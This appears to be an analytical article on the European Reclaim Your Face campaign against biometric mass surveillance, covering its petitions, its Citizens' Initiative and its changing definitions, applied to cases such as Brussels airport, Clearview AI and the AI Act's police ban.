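| Hermes Center | Italy | No | Como |
| Iuridicum Remedium | Czechia | No | Prague |
| Panoptykon Foundation | Poland | No | |
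| SHARE Foundation | Serbia | No | Belgrade |

The five others may have answered the consultation on the paper. But they include the groups behind the Como, Prague and Belgrade cases, so the campaign was not just a new name for those who wrote the paper. SHARE was an unusual member because an EU ban would not bind Serbia. It still had reason to care, because Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and had copied the GDPR and the LED into its own law almost word for word.

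### The launch and the first petition

The coalition went public on 12 November 2020 with a petition asking local, national and European policymakers to disclose how authorities were using biometric surveillance, ban biometric mass surveillance, and listen to the public. EDRi summarised these requests as "transparency, red lines, and respect for humans". The first two repeat demands from the May paper in simpler form. The third is vaguer, and it would be hard to tell when a government had met it. The petition no longer singled out the Commission and the member states, which made sense after Como and Prague, where the decisions had been up to the city.

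More than 5,000 people had signed by the next day, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. The count passed 10,000 within two weeks and reached almost 14,000 by 27 January 2021, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). More than a third of these signatures came in about a day, which suggests that the petition mostly reached people who already followed these groups.

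The coalition grew more steadily. It had 22 members on 8 January, according to EUbusiness' *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021), and over 30 by the end of the month. More than half of those came from outside the EDRi network. EDRi was particularly looking for anti-racist, LGBTQI+ and migrants' organisations, whose communities it expected surveillance to harm most. EDRi counted 39 members when the campaign opened its second, official petition in February.

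### The official petition

The second petition was a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), a formal request for a new EU law. If an ECI collects one million signatures and reaches minimum numbers in at least seven member states, the Commission must meet the organisers and respond officially. The Commission first has to register the text. On 15 October 2020, four weeks before the public launch, the organisers applied for registration. Their contact persons were Diego Naranjo of EDRi and Riccardo Coluccini, one of the Como investigators.

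On 11 November, the day before the launch, the Commission told the organisers that it could not register the whole text. The launch went ahead, and neither the press release nor EDRi's statement mentioned the ECI. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the objection was to requests that the Commission adopt a recommendation, start infringement procedures and carry out comprehensive research. Organisers can use an ECI only to ask the Commission to propose a legal act. A recommendation is not binding, and the Commission can issue one itself. An infringement procedure enforces existing law, and research produces a report.

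Two of these requests, for court action against member states and for a comprehensive study of existing systems, came straight from the May paper. The third resembled the paper's request for guidance to governments. Losing infringement procedures mattered most, because they fitted EDRi's claim that the surveillance was already illegal. The ECI had to argue for a new law instead, so its annex, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, stressed the "broad exceptions" in the existing rules. The annex conceded that the LED left governments discretion to permit such surveillance, but maintained that permitting it contradicted their other obligations.

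The organisers submitted an amended text on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021. The annex still listed four accompanying measures that were not part of the registered request: guidance for member states, an end to Commission funding for these technologies, compulsory disclosure to data protection authorities before use, and a role for the EU's ethics guidelines on AI. The Commission said it could take guidance, the role of data protection authorities and the ethics guidelines into account if it ever proposed a law. It did not mention ending the funding, one of the demands from May that it could have met without legislation.

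EDRi welcomed the registration as proof that the EU had the power to act, which it said many politicians and analysts had denied. The decision supports this by naming two possible legal bases in the EU treaties, one for data protection and one for the internal market. But registration required only that the request not "manifestly" fall outside the Commission's powers, and the Commission had not yet analysed its substance, according to EU Reporter's *European Citizens' Initiative*.

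EDRi paid for almost all of the European Citizens' Initiative. The campaign's funding record lists five payments from EDRi between 28 October 2020 and 1 August 2021, totalling €44,786, and €2,000 from the German group Digitalcourage. These sums do not cover the national campaigns. SHARE, for example, raised about €9,000 through crowdfunding for its work in Belgrade.

### Eight per cent of a million

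Signing opened on 17 February 2021. An archived page from Reclaim Your Face shows 31,284 signatures by 28 February, more than twice as many as the first petition had gathered in two and a half months. The organisers would normally have had one year to collect signatures, but the Commission extended the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic.

Reclaim Your Face reported a final count of "almost 80 thousand" signatures, about 8 per cent of the million required. Nearly two fifths of them arrived in the first twelve days, and after that the campaign averaged fewer than 3,000 a month. Germans contributed almost 30,000, by far the best national result the campaign reported, but less than half of Germany's minimum of 67,680.

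The campaign partly blamed its refusal, on principle, to use targeted advertising on social media, which it said all six successful ECIs had used. The signing rules probably also deterred supporters who worried about their personal data. Depending on their country, people had to give either their full address and date of birth or the number of an identity document. Only EU citizens could sign, which excluded most people in Belgrade. By the end the coalition had 76 organisations, which it estimated had over half a million supporters between them, so most of those supporters had not signed. The Commission had no obligation to respond.

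## How the campaign defined biometric mass surveillance

EDRi and its partners described biometric mass surveillance in four different ways between May 2020 and January 2021, and some of these groups changed the definition again in 2023. A court or police force applying a ban would need to know which systems it covered.

### Four versions

In May 2020, Jakubowska and Naranjo defined "mass surveillance" but not "biometric mass surveillance". Their glossary defines mass surveillance as general or indiscriminate processing of personal data that is "not performed in a 'targeted' way against a specific individual". They took the idea of targeting from the Council of Europe and combined it with FRA's remark that untargeted surveillance starts without prior suspicion.

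The campaign wanted a ban that went further than this definition, covering biometric processing in public spaces with "the effect or potential effect" of establishing mass surveillance. Its case studies use an even lower threshold, under which it is enough that untargeted processing could contribute to a perception of mass surveillance. A camera network used to find one missing child could later be used to find anyone, so the test of potential effect covers almost any live system. That suits campaigners who worry about function creep, but an operator could hardly prove compliance by showing what its system currently does.

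Reclaim Your Face's website gives a shorter definition on an undated page, *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane*. There, the term covers any handling of people's biometric data that is indiscriminate or "arbitrarily-targeted", whether it concerns one person or a group. Unlike the longer definition, this one does not refer to a specific individual.

EDRi's December 2020 explainer divided biometric mass surveillance into three elements: the collection, processing or storage of biometric data is indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted, it happens on a large scale, and random passers-by have no control over it or knowledge of it. This version of the definition is the easiest to apply to a real system. However, the explainer also contains a much looser sentence, under which processing "anyone's biometric data in public spaces" can count.

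The fourth version is in the main text of the European Citizens' Initiative, which Reclaim Your Face published with the annex. It asks the Commission to prohibit indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. It rules out biometric systems only "insofar as they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference" with fundamental rights, so the police could still defend a camera as proportionate, as they already could under the LED.

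The annex drops the qualification and calls for a law against "biometric identification, profiling and related processing or capture" in publicly accessible spaces, including online, on the grounds that these practices are always disproportionate. This is the clearest of the four versions and the broadest, since it sets no conditions about scale, suspicion or what passers-by know. Taken literally, it could stop a detective from running facial recognition on a street photograph of one suspect, which the May paper would have allowed under strict conditions.

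### What does "arbitrarily-targeted" add?

EDRi's explainer repeats a sentence from the May paper almost word for word, but adds "(or arbitrarily-targeted)" after "untargeted". The phrase also appears on the website and in the initiative, but none of the three gives a reason for it. The closest is the website's remark that "targeting it against individuals in an arbitrary way" is also a form of mass surveillance.

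The most likely reason is a gap in the first definition. A police officer who stops someone in the street and scans their face is targeting a specific individual, even if the officer chose them by skin colour. The portable scanners the Greek police had ordered were made for such stops. Jakubowska's later guide for EDRi, *Remote biometric identification* (2023), supports this explanation. She wrote that biometric identification becomes a form of mass surveillance when authorities use it disproportionately against groups such as migrants, and that police fingerprint scanners and mobile facial recognition can lead to racial profiling.

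The addition creates two problems. The website's wording does not mention scale, so an officer who scans a single passer-by on a hunch would be carrying out "mass" surveillance. Someone would also have to decide whether the officer had a good reason, so this part of the ban would need the case-by-case assessment that EDRi wanted to avoid.

### Who and what the term covers

The definition applies to police forces, councils, schools and companies. Jakubowska and Naranjo count streets, parks and hospitals as public spaces, along with privately owned places that the public can enter, such as shopping centres and stadiums. They also include online spaces because people now debate and organise there. The definition applies even if the operator does not intend mass surveillance. It also applies if the camera itself analyses the images and deletes them at once, since that is still processing. It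 does not cover unlocking one's own phone.

The hardest part of the scope is software that does not try to establish who somebody is. Jakubowska and Naranjo point out that, according to the EU's data protection authorities, identification does not require a name. It is enough to distinguish one person from others, as a shop does if its cameras recognise returning customers. Jakubowska and Naranjo then conclude that detecting people's appearance, behaviour or emotions also falls within the GDPR's definition of biometric processing. That does not follow, because a billboard with a camera can count smiles without telling one person from another. Greens/EFA (2021), a report commissioned by the group of that name in the European Parliament, describes billboards with cameras that classify the expressions of people looking at an advertisement.

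*Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022) found the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires unique identification, confusing. It gave mask detection during the pandemic as an example of face analysis that did not involve biometric data. The campaign used "biometric" more broadly than EU law does. It had reason to, because a person whom software marks as nervous or suspicious may suffer for it whether or not the software can identify them. A ban that borrowed the GDPR's definition would miss some of the systems the campaign opposed.

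### Six cases

EDRi's explainer describes police cameras that checked every visitor to Brussels airport against a watchlist in 2019. According to Greens/EFA, the airport had acquired the four cameras in 2017 without the knowledge of the body that supervises police data in Belgium, which later ruled that their use did not meet the conditions for lawful deployment. The case meets all three elements of the December definition. The head of the federal police compared the cameras to number-plate readers, which Belgian police could legally use. That argument failed at the time, but the comparison is a good one, because a plate reader also checks everybody to find a few people. The campaign's definition excludes plate readers only because a number plate is not part of a person's body.

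In Como, the search for blacklisted faces in the park fits the definition as well as the airport cameras do. But for its explainer, EDRi chose a different function of the system, loitering detection. Software can detect loitering by tracking a human shape that stays in one place for too long, without making a face template. That counts as biometric mass surveillance only under the campaign's broad meaning of "biometric".

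According to the explainer, Slovenian police in 2020 used widespread facial recognition combined with social media monitoring against anyone who attended a legitimate protest. If EDRi's account is right, this surveillance was "arbitrarily-targeted" because the police singled people out for attending a protest, not for a suspected crime. The example would be much weaker if they had looked only for a person filmed breaking a window. The explainer does not say how many people the police identified or whether they used live cameras or recordings. *Biometric recognition systems*, by campaign partner AlgorithmWatch, applies the term to a similar case in Russia, where the authorities used surveillance footage and social media images to identify and arrest people who had been at Alexei Navalny's funeral.

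**Clearview AI**, an American company, indiscriminately copied photographs from sites such as Facebook and YouTube into a database and sold police forces the ability to search it. An officer who uploads a picture of one suspect is making a targeted search, but the system compares that face with those of countless people who have nothing to do with the case. At a station, the police compare thousands of passers-by with a short list. The campaign's definition covers both practices because it depends on whose data the system processes, not on whom the police want to find. It covers Clearview only because "public spaces" includes the internet. Jakubowska and Naranjo raised the same objection to SPIRIT, an EU-funded research project that involved police bodies from four countries and planned to match faces from social media.

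The EU also funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to detect lies by analysing the faces of people who wanted to enter the EU. It ended in August 2019, and no real travellers took part in its Greek pilots. Jakubowska and Naranjo admit that it "would not meet the criteria of indiscriminately processing the data of passersby". They include it anyway because it was not aimed at specific people of lawful interest, it involved an unequal power relationship, and such systems usually target marginalised people. This stretches the term too far, because ordinary passport control also checks travellers whom nobody suspects, and border guards have power over them too. The better objection to iBorderCtrl is that it probably could not detect lies. Jakubowska and Naranjo cite a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues that found no scientific support for companies' claims to detect emotions from video.

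Jakubowska and Naranjo place the Marseille school gates "firmly within the scope" of the ban, as a mass identification system in a public space that young people have to attend. But they define a public space as one open to everybody, and the gates were meant to keep outsiders out. The pupils would have enrolled, known about the cameras and signed consent forms, so they were hardly random passers-by. They did lack control, though, since they could not freely refuse. EDRi's 2023 guide handles this more convincingly. It says that a system in which one enrolled person steps up to a kiosk is usually not mass surveillance, but warns that schools' power over pupils can make even verification an unacceptable violation of their rights.

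### Is a watchlist search targeted?

Defenders of live facial recognition most often argue that the police are looking for particular people. London's Metropolitan Police made this argument when it introduced the cameras in 2020. According to City AM's *Met Police to begin using facial recognition cameras in London*, the force promised that intelligence would guide each deployment, officers would draw up a new watchlist every time, and the cameras would cover a "small, targeted area". ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights* reported that the British data protection regulator said such use might be strictly necessary if it was well governed and targeted. EU law no longer binds the United Kingdom, but the argument would be the same in the EU.

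EDRi argues that a live scanning system has to scan everyone to find one person. Engineers usually call identification one-to-many matching, but in the 2023 guide Jakubowska describes live scanning as many-to-many, since "even if only one person is being searched for – every single person gets scanned". She concludes that such a system can never target a specific individual. Greens/EFA also recommended banning both indiscriminate and "targeted" remote identification, arguing that both amount to mass surveillance.

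The police and EDRi agree that the camera, in the words of a Metropolitan Police leaflet, "scans the faces of people as they pass by". The police call the operation targeted because they are looking for people on a list, while EDRi calls it untargeted because the camera scans people in the street whether or not they are listed. A definition based on whose data the system processes supports EDRi's view. Big Brother Watch (2025), another partner in the campaign, said that police cameras had scanned more than 3 million people in London in a year. In roughly the same period, the cameras led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is more than 3,000 scans for each arrest, although some people probably walked past more than once.

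A search that affects everyone is not necessarily wrong. Airport staff X-ray every passenger's bag to find a few weapons, and most people accept this. Jean-Michel Mis, a French member of parliament whose 2021 report Christakis and colleagues quote, defended trials of live facial recognition without relying on the word "targeted". He accepted that people have a right to anonymity in public but thought it had to be balanced against their shared security. EDRi cannot answer him with its definition alone and has to rely on its arguments about proportionality and the essence of privacy.

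The police have a stronger answer to the third element of the December definition, which concerns control and knowledge. After winning a court case over the cameras, the Metropolitan Police insisted in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that "This is not secret surveillance" and that it put up clear signs. Passers-by who read the signs know about the scanning, but they can avoid it only by going another way. EDRi's 2023 guide addresses this argument by treating a system as remote even where there are warning notices.

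The purpose of a deployment can also change while the method stays the same. In May 2026, London police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). If the watchlist included only wanted criminals, this would be very different from what EDRi described in Slovenia, but a marcher could not tell who was on the list.

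### Too broad or too narrow?

Christakis and colleagues criticised the European debate for treating facial recognition as a single thing. They followed the CNIL, which wrote in 2019 that "Behind the catch-all term, there are multiple use cases" and called for each use to be assessed separately. They also objected that studies of biometric mass surveillance mix facial recognition in public spaces with other matters. One EDRi report included fingerprints in identity cards and the Pegasus spyware. The Greens/EFA report included streetlamps in Rotterdam that tried to detect suspicious behaviour without recording characteristics specific to any individual.

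This is a fair criticism of the case studies. Someone who learns that biometric mass surveillance is common in Europe may picture live cameras, but some of the evidence is about passports and phone apps. The criticism is weaker against a general ban. Judging each use separately is slow, and campaigners wanted a ban because regulators were already struggling to keep up.

The Greens/EFA definition is narrower in one respect. It covers only surveillance that takes place without prior criminal suspicion, at a distance, in public and continuously, and that checks people against a database. The last condition would exclude loitering alerts. Yet the report also recommends banning "behavioural" surveillance, which suggests that the word "biometric" was too narrow for everything it opposed.

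### The 2023 redefinition

Jakubowska, the May paper's lead author, later edited *Beyond the Face*, which SHARE Foundation presented in Berlin and Brussels in December 2023. In it, Perkov and colleagues define a practice as biometric mass surveillance if a system captures or processes "multiple people's biometric features at once" and any of those people might not be aware of it. The definition does not require the system to identify anybody, and it excludes consensual phone unlocking.

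The new definition leaves out targeting, suspicion and arbitrariness. It closely follows the explanation of "remote" in EDRi's guide from that January. Both depend on whether a system can scan several people and whether those people might not know they are being scanned. In the guide, an airport kiosk that scans one enrolled traveller is not remote, but ceiling cameras used to find people who have not enrolled are remote because they scan everyone.

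This solves the watchlist problem, because it no longer matters whom the police are looking for. But Perkov and colleagues define biometric features as faces, eyes and voices *before* any technical processing, and a system needs only to capture them to qualify. Read literally, the definition includes an ordinary CCTV camera with no recognition software, so a legislator would have to replace "captures and/or processes" with something narrower.

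The book also discusses whether regulators have focused too much on identification. A shop can sort customers by hair colour without knowing who they are, so rules about identification would not stop it.

### The narrower ban in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The proposal included a ban, with exceptions, on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Reclaim Your Face welcomed the principle in *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation*, but objected that the ban did not cover companies or public authorities other than the police, that its exceptions were too broad, and that police could still identify people from recordings. EDRi's guide argued that identifying people from recordings can be worse than doing so in real time, because it lets the authorities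 reconstruct where somebody went over weeks or years.

EU lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, and its prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. The police ban in Article 5 still covers only live identification. Under its exceptions, police may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police can use these exceptions only if national law permits it, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the use in advance. Approval can last a long time, as with the permit of up to 12 months for Prague airport.

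The Act and the 2023 redefinition treat the six cases very differently:

| Case | 2023 redefinition | AI Act as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brussels airport | Covered | Banned unless an exception applies and the police have approval |
| Como, loitering alerts | Covered | Outside the police ban, because the software identifies nobody |
| Slovenian protests | Covered if police processed images of crowds | Outside the ban if police used recordings, though a separate rule forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person |
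| Clearview AI | Probably covered | Untargeted scraping of faces to build a database banned |
| iBorderCtrl | Not covered, as travellers knowingly faced the camera one by one | Allowed as a high-risk system |
| Marseille school gates | Not covered if pupils passed one by one | Outside the police ban, but the GDPR applies |

The ban on scraping, the practice Clearview AI is known for, is the campaign's clearest gain. It closely resembles a ban EDRi's guide had proposed, although it applies to building the database, whether or not police scan anyone in a street.

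Lawmakers adopted the police's meaning of "targeted" for watchlists. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act allows live identification only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual", even though the camera must also scan everyone else who walks past.
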